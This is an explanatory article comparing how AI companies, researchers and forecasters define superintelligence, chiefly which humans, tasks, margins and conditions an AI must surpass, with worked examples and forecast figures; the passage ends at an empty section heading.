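# Which humans a superintelligence must surpass: the definitions used by AI companies and forecasters, 2023 to 2026

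## What a definition of superintelligence has to specify

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that surpasses humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. AI companies, their leaders and the forecasters who predict when it will arrive differ on which humans it must surpass. Some compare the AI with the best individual at each task, others with a large organisation, everyone alive, or people who use AI themselves.

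The word "superintelligence" usually appears alongside "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which means AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud described such systems in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. According to *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Gubrud meant machines that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in place of human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

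Definitions of AGI set very different bars. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, use the median human on most cognitive tasks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets the highest bar of the four, reserving "full" AGI for a system at or above the level of top experts in essentially all cognitive work. By its own account, no individual human has this type of intelligence, and only a large group of top experts combined would. Genewein and colleagues would arguably already count expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks as a form of superintelligence, so the same system could be AGI under one definition and superintelligence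 under another.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

### Four choices

*Keep the Future Human* gives two reasons why there is no single human level. People differ enormously in their ability at any one kind of work. An AI's strengths also need not match a person's, so it will be far ahead in some abilities while still behind in others. *A Definition of AGI* measures this unevenness by splitting general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and adapting human psychometric tests to each. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57 percent overall. It did well in domains that depend on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories.

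A comparison between an AI and people must therefore specify four things. The *human baseline* is the person, group or population whose performance the AI must exceed. The *task scope* is the set of tasks on which they are compared. The *margin* is how far above the baseline the AI must be. The *conditions* are the time, tools, money and number of AI copies that each side may use.

Few definitions specify all four. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for grading AI systems, does so for its top level. The baseline is a vetted set of expert teams, or the best automated system if that is stronger, and the scope is every family of tasks in a fixed battery. Both sides work with the same infrastructure and price caps. To meet the required margin, the AI's average lead over the experts in each family, divided by the standard error of that lead, must reach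 a threshold such as 2.

The threshold is exact, but it measures confidence that a lead exists, not the size of the lead. The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so even a small lead can pass if the family has enough tasks. If the leads on single tasks have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average lead of a tenth of a point clears the threshold once the family holds 400 tasks, though hardly anyone would call a lead that small "super".

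*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against using humans as the baseline, because this limits evaluation to human tasks and human constraints, even though systems that learn by self-play or search can surpass human performance without imitating it. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to a new task instead. But it defines "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, so the definition still has to specify which humans.

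### Good and Bostrom

The recent definitions descend from a few older ones. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition requires the machine to be far better than the cleverest individual at all intellectual activities, not nearly all, and sets no further conditions. Good used it to argue that such a machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.

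Three decades later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. "Practically every" replaces the earlier "all", so a machine can fail in some obscure field and still qualify. The definition allows any physical form (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and does not require consciousness, but it excludes companies and the scientific community. Bostrom granted that these can do things no individual can, but argued that they are not intellects and are worse than a single brain at many things. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation.

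In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom again defined the term, tentatively, this time as an intellect far beyond "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Humans" could mean typical people, the best people or everybody together. On the same page, he describes an "engineering superintelligence" as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best current human minds in engineering. Thirty pages later, the general definition also refers to "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This specifies the human baseline more precisely but reduces the scope from "virtually all" domains to "many". Bostrom admits that this is still quite vague and divides superintelligence into three forms.

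*Speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A simulated human brain running at ten thousand times biological speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis need not be better than a person's, so speed superintelligence surpasses a human only when time is limited.

*Collective superintelligence* is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom would count firms, academic communities and even all of humankind as such cognitive systems, so the standard is far above any individual's performance. As an illustration, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of the calibre of Newton or Einstein appears once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of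 them alive at once. Bostrom specifies the early twenty-first century as the point of comparison because present-day humanity would be nearly superintelligent by Pleistocene standards.

*Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Its intelligence must be at least as far above human intelligence as human intelligence is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

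Bostrom treats the three forms of superintelligence as equivalent in that any of them could in time build the others, but they set different standards. Someone testing for speed or quality would compare the machine with a human mind, and someone testing for the collective form would compare it with every organisation on Earth.

The choice of words also matters for forecasts. Bostrom's 2014 book draws on a survey of AI experts, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents in more detail. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine able to practise most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The follow-up question concerned a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Both definitions cover most professions, but the second raises the baseline from a typical human to every human, and the margin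 from "at least as well" to "greatly". The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of getting from the first to the second within two years, and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Their answers do not separate the time needed to catch up with the best person in each profession from the time needed to pull far ahead.

### Two people and an AI

"Smarter than any human" and "better than the best human at every task" are different claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose the world has only two people and two tasks, and examiners score each person on each task out of 10.

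| | Mathematics | Law | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Person B | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| AI | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Best person at each task | 9 (A) | 8 (B) | 8.5 |

The AI averages 8 and both people average 6, so in one valid sense it is smarter than any human in this example. But it comes second at both tasks, so anyone who wants a mathematician would still do better to hire A, and anyone who wants a lawyer would do better to hire B. The bottom row combines the best human score for each task, which comes from a different person in each column, and its average of 8.5 is higher than the AI's.

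Let a(t) be the AI's score on task t, h(t) the score of person h, and g(t) the score of a group of people.

| Baseline | The AI exceeds it when |
| --- | --- |
| An individual's average | mean of a(t) > mean of h(t), for every person h |
| Per-task best human | a(t) > max over h of h(t), for every task t |
| A group | a(t) > g(t), for every task t |

An AI that beats the best human at every task must also beat every individual on average, because nobody's average can be higher than the average of the best scores. The AI in the example shows that an AI can beat every individual on average without beating the best human at every task. Good's wording, read literally, belongs in the "per-task best human" row, because surpassing every person at every activity means surpassing the best person at each one.

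Using an average also requires a decision about scope, because it depends on how much each task counts. Let mathematics have weight w and law the remaining 1 − w. Then the AI scores 7.5 + w, A scores 3 + 6w and B scores 8 − 4w, and the AI is ahead of both people only while w lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If mathematics counts for more than nine-tenths, A is the smartest of the three. The per-task comparison needs no weights, but the claim of superintelligence fails if anyone matches or beats the AI on a single task, which becomes more likely as the list of tasks grows. That is a good reason for Bostrom to qualify his definitions with "practically" and "virtually".

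Using a different kind of average does not solve this problem. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary mean because a system could look general while failing completely at one ability, such as memory. It proposes a family of means that penalize uneven scores with increasing severity. One of these is the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. It gives A about 5.2, B about 5.7 and the AI just under 8. The AI's lead over each person is larger than under the ordinary mean, although it is still second at both tasks.

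A definition of superintelligence has to specify how far an AI must surpass humans. Suppose an AI scores 9.1 and 8.1 on two tasks where the best human scores are 9 and 8. That lead would be too small under the definition in *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016), which requires a superintelligence to be "strongly superhuman" in every cognitive domain except those where it already performs optimally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls a machine "strongly superhuman" in a domain if it is better than all humans by a significant margin, and "weakly superhuman" if it is better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time. The exception is needed because two competent players always draw in games like noughts and crosses, so no AI could satisfy a definition that required a lead at every task.

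The table also leaves out the test conditions. A might get a 6 in law if given a week and a law library instead of an hour in an examination hall. Genewein and colleagues observe that human performance also changes over longer periods, as technology and education improve. AI performance is just as sensitive to test conditions. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an agent explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal for itself. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with the standard testing software, and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

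### A job for two

So far A and B have worked alone. Now they have one month to set up a pension fund, which requires a mathematical model and a contract, each of level 8 or better. Each part is a month's work for one person. A cannot write the contract and B cannot build the model, but together they finish on time. If a finished project scores 1 and an unfinished one 0, the maximum over individuals is 0 and g(t) is 1.

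The AI in the table fails because its law score is half a point too low. A much stronger AI, scoring 9.5 in mathematics and 8.5 in law, would beat the best person at both and have the skills the project needs. At human pace, though, a single copy would need two months to do the work, and the project allows only one. Two copies, or one copy working at double speed, could finish in time, but the scores for mathematics and law don't measure speed or the number of copies. An AI that does finish outperforms every individual, since none of them could complete the project alone, but it only equals the pair, who could.

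*Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, uses the same comparison to define collective intelligence. A group has it when its joint result is better than what its best member would achieve alone. Adding or improving members does not guarantee this, because agents that never read one another's work are still working separately, however good each one is. g(t) therefore depends on the kind of task and on how people organise themselves, as well as on who they are. If a group can always hand the job to its best member, g(t) is at least as high as the best individual's score, and the group is the hardest baseline to beat in the notation above.

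Writers on superintelligence disagree about whether it must surpass groups of humans as well as individuals. Yudkowsky includes groups, holding that almost always, no human or human group should be able to predictably correct a superintelligence's estimates. Good did not include them, although his argument that a machine surpassing "any man" could design better machines seems to need it. Bostrom noted in 1998 that a new computer chip took about 400 engineers to design, and a machine better than any one of them would not necessarily be better than all 400 working together. Good would have had to require that the machine surpass the whole design team, or else say how many copies of it may run.

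## Better than the best individual at every cognitive task

Most research papers and forecasts compare AI with the best individual at each task, not with groups. An early example is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed nine definitions of AGI. It noted that one of the best known, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, doesn't specify which tasks or which people. To specify the people, the paper defined levels of performance by human percentiles.

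| Level | Performance |
| --- | --- |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100 percent of humans |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill, so an AI's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the middle levels harder to reach than they sound. Most adults can't program, so someone who has just finished a beginners' course may program better than most of humanity and still rank near the bottom among programmers.

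Morris and colleagues rate systems both on single tasks and in general. They place AlphaFold at Level 5 for a single task, because it predicts protein shapes better than the world's top scientists. They define artificial superintelligence as a system that reaches Level 5 across a wide range of tasks. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1 overall, but at Level 2 for short essays and simple coding.

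The step from Level 4 to Level 5 is larger than the percentiles suggest. In a profession with a million members, 10,000 people may still outperform an AI at the 99th percentile, but none outperform one at Level 5. The paper places Deep Blue and AlphaGo at Level 4, although Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and AlphaGo beat one of the strongest Go players in 2016. It places Stockfish and AlphaZero, later programs that no human player can match, at Level 5.

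Morris and colleagues did not propose a list of tasks or a pass mark. They expected the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100 percent, since people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. They also left open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, noting that a driver without any modern safety technology would be a poor comparison for a self-driving car. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, addresses the missing list by proposing a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Level 5 requires no minimum margin, so any lead over everyone is enough.

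### The AI 2027 milestones

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast to use this baseline, does set a margin. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research until those systems become superintelligent. A supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), defines four milestones on the way. Its dates for them assume that the first arrives in March 2027.

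| Milestone | Human baseline | Lead in skill | Speed, copies and cost | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | The company's top coder, on coding tasks in AI research | None | 30 times as fast; 30 agents for every human researcher; 5 percent of the company's computing budget | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher | None | The same | July 2027 |
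| Superintelligent AI researcher | The best human AI researcher | Twice the gap between the company's median researcher and the best | 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | The best professional in each field, at every cognitive task | Twice the gap between the median professional and the best | "Roughly" those of the superhuman AI researcher | April 2028 |

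"30 times as fast" refers to the time taken to complete a task, not how fast the AI writes. A company with 1,000 researchers would need to be able to run 30,000 agents, each finishing coding tasks in a thirtieth of the top coder's time. If the work can be split cleanly among the agents, their output equals that of 900,000 top coders. So even the lowest milestone compares the AI with an individual only in skill, and requires it to produce many times the output of the company's whole coding staff.

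Under the cost condition, a model can come to count as a superhuman coder without any change in the model or the humans it is compared with. If a company doubles its computing budget without hiring anyone, 5 percent of the budget pays for twice as much computing, so a model that was too expensive to qualify may now qualify.

The required lead in skill depends on how widely human ability varies. Suppose the best researcher's work is worth 8 times the median researcher's, a gap of three doublings. A lead of twice that gap is six doublings, so a superintelligent AI researcher's work would have to be worth 64 times the best researcher's. Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe the lead as "2 doublings more" than the human gap, which would make it five doublings, or 32 times. The two versions agree only if the best researcher's work is worth exactly four times the median researcher's.

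Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long each step toward superintelligence would take if only humans did the research, with no extra computing power. Going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take about 4 years, unless the first superhuman coder already qualifies as one, and the next step would take 19. The last and longest step, from one profession to every cognitive task, would take 95 years, with an 80 percent interval from 2.4 years to a million. They forecast that this step will take about five months only because they expect AI to be speeding up research 250-fold at the start of the step and 2,000-fold by the end. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

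Forecasters at Sentinel have also adopted the definition, giving dates for an AI "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". Their individual medians ranged from 2028 to 2050, with a median of 2031. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has meanwhile changed its first milestone to an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Applying that definition doesn't require identifying the best coder, but it changes the baseline to the company's entire engineering staff.

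### Wordings in the campaign for a ban

Campaigners against superintelligence use the same baseline, but its scope varies. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released its Statement on Superintelligence. Hundreds of people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

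The scope of the ban depends on which of the campaign's texts is used to define superintelligence. A signatory writing in Asia Times uses the Statement's description, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Institute's press release, in a version by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". An AI that narrowly beat everyone at 60 percent of cognitive tasks and lost at the rest would be banned under the press release's definition but not under the Statement's. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) gives a vaguer definition, AI "vastly more capable than humans", which doesn't specify which tasks or which humans.

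The press release's definition is arguably more useful for a ban. A ban is meant to stop developers before they build a system that nobody can control, and a lower threshold stops them earlier, though it would also ban more systems that turn out to be harmless.

*The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes beyond cognitive tasks. It describes superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. Read literally, "all" rules out the exception that MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2016 for domains where a superintelligence already performs optimally. "Humans" is also hard to read as "individuals" here, because no single person has much military capacity.

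MIRI's supporting argument, though, compares AI with individuals. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. If other skills follow the same pattern, requiring AI to surpass the best professional rather than the median one should delay a forecast by only about a year. MIRI gives reasons to expect this pattern elsewhere, such as that adding computing power to an AI is easier than enlarging a human brain. But few professions allow the kind of practice that Go does, where a program can play itself millions of times and learn immediately who won.

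### Turning the baseline into a forecasting question

People who run forecasting questions need a rule for deciding when the event has happened. "Better than the best human at every cognitive task" is not enough, because someone still has to choose the tasks and find the best human at each.

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how long after a "weak" form of AGI the first superintelligent AI would arrive. The median answer fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 32.6 by October 2025 and 28.1 by mid-2026. The mid-2026 figure came from 357 forecasters, with a range of 8.45 to 117 months. The site's median forecast for weak AGI was September 2027, so simply adding the two medians gives a superintelligent AI in early 2030.

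Forecasters expect superintelligence sooner when the definition covers fewer tasks. In *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, Barnett asked instead about a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions but does not act. In late 2024, the median forecast for the oracle was 19.7 months after weak AGI, less than half the figure for a superintelligent AI. By October 2025, the medians were closer, at 22.4 months for the oracle and 32.6 months for the superintelligent AI.

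Metaculus uses fixed tests to decide when AGI has arrived. One requirement, which *Forecasting AGI* quotes, is "at least 75% accuracy in every task and 90% mean accuracy" across a set of tasks. A system that scores 74 percent on one task and 100 percent on all the others would fail. Such a rule is easy to apply, and nobody has to find out what the best person would score. A question about superintelligence could use the same method, but someone would first have to set a score for each task that is reliably above the best human's.

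A panel vote is another way to settle the question. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked whether most members of its own panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and if so in which year. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The Institute's definition of AGI is unusually specific:

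- *Human baseline:* the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at the standard of 2025.
- *Task scope:* at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each of those occupations.
- *Conditions:* the system is commercially available and costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree this century. Assuming that it does, the median expert's year was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Because these years assume agreement this century, someone who held both of the median expert's views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only about 40 percent.

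This milestone is below superintelligence. In an occupation with a million members, 100,000 people could still be better than the AI, and the AI could be worse than almost everyone at a tenth of the tasks. On Morris and colleagues' ladder, it corresponds roughly to Level 3, two levels short of superintelligence. But in a footnote, the Institute describes the same milestone as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be close to Level 5. Respondents would be forecasting different events depending on whether they remembered the footnote or the main definition.

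An AI that reached Sentinel's milestone, being much better than the best human at every cognitive task, would also beat the 90th-percentile professional at the cognitive parts of every job. The Institute's milestone should therefore come first, unless high costs or a delay in commercial release hold it back. But Sentinel's median forecaster expected the harder milestone in 2031, 19 years before the median expert's date for the easier one. The different definitions cannot fully explain this gap, so the two groups also disagree about the speed of AI progress.

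### Why compare AI with a champion

The main advantage of this baseline is that testers can compare an AI with specific people. They can give the same problems to the AI and to the world's leading chess player or a Fields medallist, then publish the scores, which they cannot do with all of humanity. A claim that an AI meets the baseline is also easy to refute, since a critic needs to find only one cognitive task at which someone still does better.

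Forecasting shows how this works in practice because it has clear scores and known experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 on the benchmark's questions built from sources such as economic and conflict data. A system from Cassi then ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on questions from prediction markets, which the Institute considers in some ways a better test of human-like skill.

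But the median superforecaster forecast is not the best human forecast. Metaculus also scores AI systems against its professional forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the AI systems were still far behind them in May 2026. The AI systems were only approaching the Community Prediction, which combines the forecasts of everyone on the site. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots trailed the professionals in all four quarterly contests between July 2024 and June 2025, by about 9 to 20 points, with the two largest deficits in the last two contests.

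The comparison can also be unfair to the AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the paper compares a single model's forecast with the median forecast of many superforecasters. Combining forecasts cancels out some individual errors, so the median is often more accurate than most of the people who contributed to it. An AI that is less accurate than the median may still be more accurate than nearly every individual superforecaster.

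Whether AI had surpassed humans at forecasting in mid-2026 depended on which humans it was compared with. Professional forecasters still led in May 2026, which was enough to disprove any claim that AI had surpassed humans at every cognitive task, whatever it had achieved in mathematics or programming.

### One odd task can block the label

The definition is easy to refute, but this has a drawback, because "every task" includes some very strange ones, such as guessing what a particular woman dreamed last night. She is the best in the world at this because she has information that nobody else has, and greater intelligence would not help an AI much. An AI could be better than every human at every science and still fail a literal reading of the definition because she is better at this one task.

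Measurement error makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI is better than the best human at all of 1,000 tasks, and each test identifies the better performer 99 percent of the time. The AI will still lose about ten tests. If the errors are independent, its chance of winning all 1,000 is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

Defenders of the baseline have good replies to both problems. Testers can repeat any test the AI loses, which usually distinguishes a real weakness from bad luck. They can also give both sides the same information, which rules out the dream example. If odd cases remain, a definition can require "essentially all" tasks, as the Statement on Superintelligence does, or a very high percentage, as Morris and colleagues suggest.

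Relaxing "every" gives up part of the advantage, however, because one failed task no longer refutes the claim. Critics have to show that the failures exceed the allowance, and the result depends on how testers divide up the tasks. If medicine is one task out of a hundred, an AI that fails only at medicine passes a 95 percent threshold. If the testers instead count 50 medical specialties as separate tasks, the same AI succeeds at only 99 out of 149, or 66 percent, and misses the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute limits this problem by applying its 90 percent threshold within each occupation, so an AI cannot make up for poor results in medicine with good results in accounting.

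Requiring an AI to surpass the best individual at literally every cognitive task seems too strict for a useful label, but the tasks at which it fails are still worth reporting individually. In *AI 2027*, the fictional model of early 2026 knows more facts than any human but is bad at video games it hasn't played before. *AI 2027* treats this seemingly trivial failure as a sign that the model can't yet carry out long tasks without close management.

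### Nobody knows who is best at most tasks

For many tasks, it is hard to identify the best individual. Chess has a world ranking, but there is none for calming a frightened patient or drafting a contract. The most talented person at a task may never have tried it. Testing a sample is unlikely to find the best person even within one profession. If testers pick 200 people at random from a profession of a million, the chance that the best one is among them is 1 in 5,000.

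The best person alive can be much better than the best person in a sample. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above it. An AI that narrowly beats the best of 100 volunteers would still be about 2.4 standard deviations below the best of a million.

In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated that the best human would average about 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which both people and AI systems have scores. They could not take this figure directly from the data, because the score on a single run depends partly on luck and on the difficulty of the particular task. The median human run scored 0.66 after eight hours of work, and the 90th percentile was around 1.22. *AI 2027* puts "top expert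 humans" with eight hours at 1.3. An AI that scored 1.4 would therefore surpass the top experts in *AI 2027* but not the best human in *Timelines Forecast*.

The choice of human testers also changes how hard a milestone looks. METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled human needs. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would have to handle real work tasks that take the best, strongly motivated humans six months. Lifland put the requirement at ten years for an extrapolation of METR's tasks, with people timed in METR's usual way. This twentyfold difference comes partly from the tasks and partly from the people.

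One way to make the best individual identifiable is to choose a small population. The first *AI 2027* milestone compares the AI with the company's top coder, whom managers and colleagues could probably identify. But the milestone for superintelligence compares the AI with professionals across a whole field, so this solution doesn't work there. Another option is to use a percentile. A few hundred test-takers are enough to estimate the 90th percentile of a profession reasonably well, but this is a lower baseline than the best individual, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

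A large margin is the most convincing answer. If an AI far outperforms every expert testers can find, an undiscovered genius is unlikely to match it. In the normal-distribution example, a lead of three standard deviations over the best of 100 people would put the AI above the typical best of a million. This answer does not work for a definition like Level 5, which accepts any lead.

### A panel of champions is more than one person

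No single person is the best at every cognitive task, so an AI that meets this standard must surpass the best person at each one, who may differ from task to task. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* explains that the *AI 2027* definition requires an AI to be a better physicist than Einstein and a better strategist than Sun Tzu.

One objection is that this standard sets the bar too high. An AI could be a better physicist than Einstein and at the 99th percentile of skilled people in every other field. No human has come close to that combination, and Elon Musk's phrase "smarter than any human" seems to fit it. Yet the AI would not be superintelligent by the per-task standard, because the best human lawyer would still be better at law. Defenders can reply that the per-task standard settles a practical question that Musk's looser phrase leaves open, which is whether people are still better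 than the AI at any cognitive task.

The opposite objection is that the bar is too low, because it compares the AI with only one person at a time. In the pension-fund example, a single AI working at human pace was better than either specialist but too slow to do both their jobs in a month. Kokotajlo and Lifland's requirement of 30 times the speed and 30 times as many agents would remove that problem, but the two specialists together could still outperform a system that only just reached Level 5.

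## Better than a large organisation of experts

A definition can compare a superintelligence with groups of people as well as individuals. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed version, specifying the group's size, the time it has and the technology it may use.

### From the median person to the best possible group

Their AGI only has to match the median person. An ASI must have superhuman abilities in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaFold and AlphaGo don't qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. An ASI must also outperform large collectives of human experts, whereas the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale only requires an AI to outperform individuals.

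A footnote defines the performance of a collective as the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". Let gₙ(t) be the best score that any group of n people could achieve on task t, so that g₁(t) is the best individual's score. The AI exceeds the baseline when

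a(t) > max over n of gₙ(t), for virtually every task t.

The best size for the organisation depends on the task. A committee of 500 would probably write a worse novel than the best living novelist, so for novels n is 1 and the AI has to beat that novelist. For designing a computer chip, n may be 400 or more. The footnote means that a qualifying system must also beat the best individual at virtually every task, whereas without it an AI could pass by writing a better novel than the committee.

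The words "well-coordinated" and "hypothetically" set the baseline above any real organisation. Firms and universities duplicate work and lose information between departments. Genewein and colleagues note that people communicate slowly, so large organisations often need deep hierarchies to make decisions. An AI that outperformed every existing research institute might still fall short of what their researchers could achieve under ideal management.

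Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with large groups of humans because a single ASI may itself consist of millions of copies. One language model already holds a huge number of conversations at once, and an observer could count it as one AI or a million. Comparing it with a single person would seem fair only if it counted as one. Using large groups as the standard avoids having to decide how to count.

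### 300,000 person-years

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They compare the group's size to that of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts have the technology of 2010, so they cannot build a superintelligence to solve the problem. An ASI would reliably outperform this group in a tenth of the time or less.

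If the group has 30,000 members, it puts in 300,000 person-years of work, and the AI has at most one year to do better. The group is 75 times as large as the team of 400 chip designers in Bostrom's example.

The simplest way for an AI to match this group is to run one copy for each expert, at ten times human speed. If each copy is as capable as the expert it replaces, the copies can reproduce ten years of the group's thinking in one year. More generally, N copies running at s times human speed must meet two conditions:

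- *Total work:* N × s must be at least 300,000, so that one year of AI work equals 300,000 person-years.
- *Work in sequence:* s must be at least 10 if the problem is a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before.

A million copies running at human speed easily meet the first condition but fail the second, because in one year they can complete only a tenth of the chain.

Some problems also involve waiting. However fast an AI thinks, it cannot run a trial in one year that tests whether a drug still protects patients five years after treatment. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that experiments run in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely enough. The requirement to finish in a tenth of the time makes more sense if it applies only to the thinking.

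These numbers are imprecise. In their summary, Genewein and colleagues mention only "thousands" of experts working for years. If that means 5,000 people for five years, the total is 25,000 person-years, a twelfth of the earlier figure. For forecasts, at least, this difference matters less than it seems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If the number of copies a company can run grows equally fast, it will increase twelvefold in about 13 months.

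### Companies as the baseline

Other definitions compare AI with real organisations. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It says that within a decade, AI systems could conceivably be more skilled than experts in most fields and match the output of "one of today's largest corporations".

The prediction sets a low threshold for systems far beyond AGI. An AI can exceed expert skill without matching the best expert, and it only has to equal the corporation's output. "AI systems" could also mean all such systems together, so no single system would need to match that output. Enough copies of an AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, could probably do the work of a large company.

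At least one paper, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), treats the prediction as being about AGI. It lists the prediction in a table of expert opinions on when AGI will arrive, and separately defines superintelligence as an AGI that far surpasses the smartest human in every domain.

"One of today's largest corporations" is also hard to quantify. The largest employers and the most valuable companies are different firms, and much of what a big retailer does is physical work that software can't do alone.

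Altman gave a more specific test in August 2025, when the interviewer Cleo Abram asked how people would know that superintelligence had arrived. According to The Singju Post's transcript, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025), he imagined a system that did better AI research than the whole OpenAI research team and could run OpenAI better than he could. He said such a system "would feel like superintelligence to me".

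This test compares an AI with a team at research and with an individual at management. Altman then restated it as being better than "the best researchers" and better than other people at their jobs, which compares the AI with individuals. An AI could be a better researcher than anyone at OpenAI and still do worse research than all of OpenAI's researchers working together.

A company could run Altman's test, which is an advantage over the DeepMind illustration. Altman described OpenAI deciding that the best use of its chips was to let the AI choose which experiments to run. To test this, the company could give half of its chips to the AI and half to its researchers, then compare the results after six months. The result would apply only to AI research, and a system that outperformed the researchers might still be poor at other work, such as law.

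### A country of geniuses

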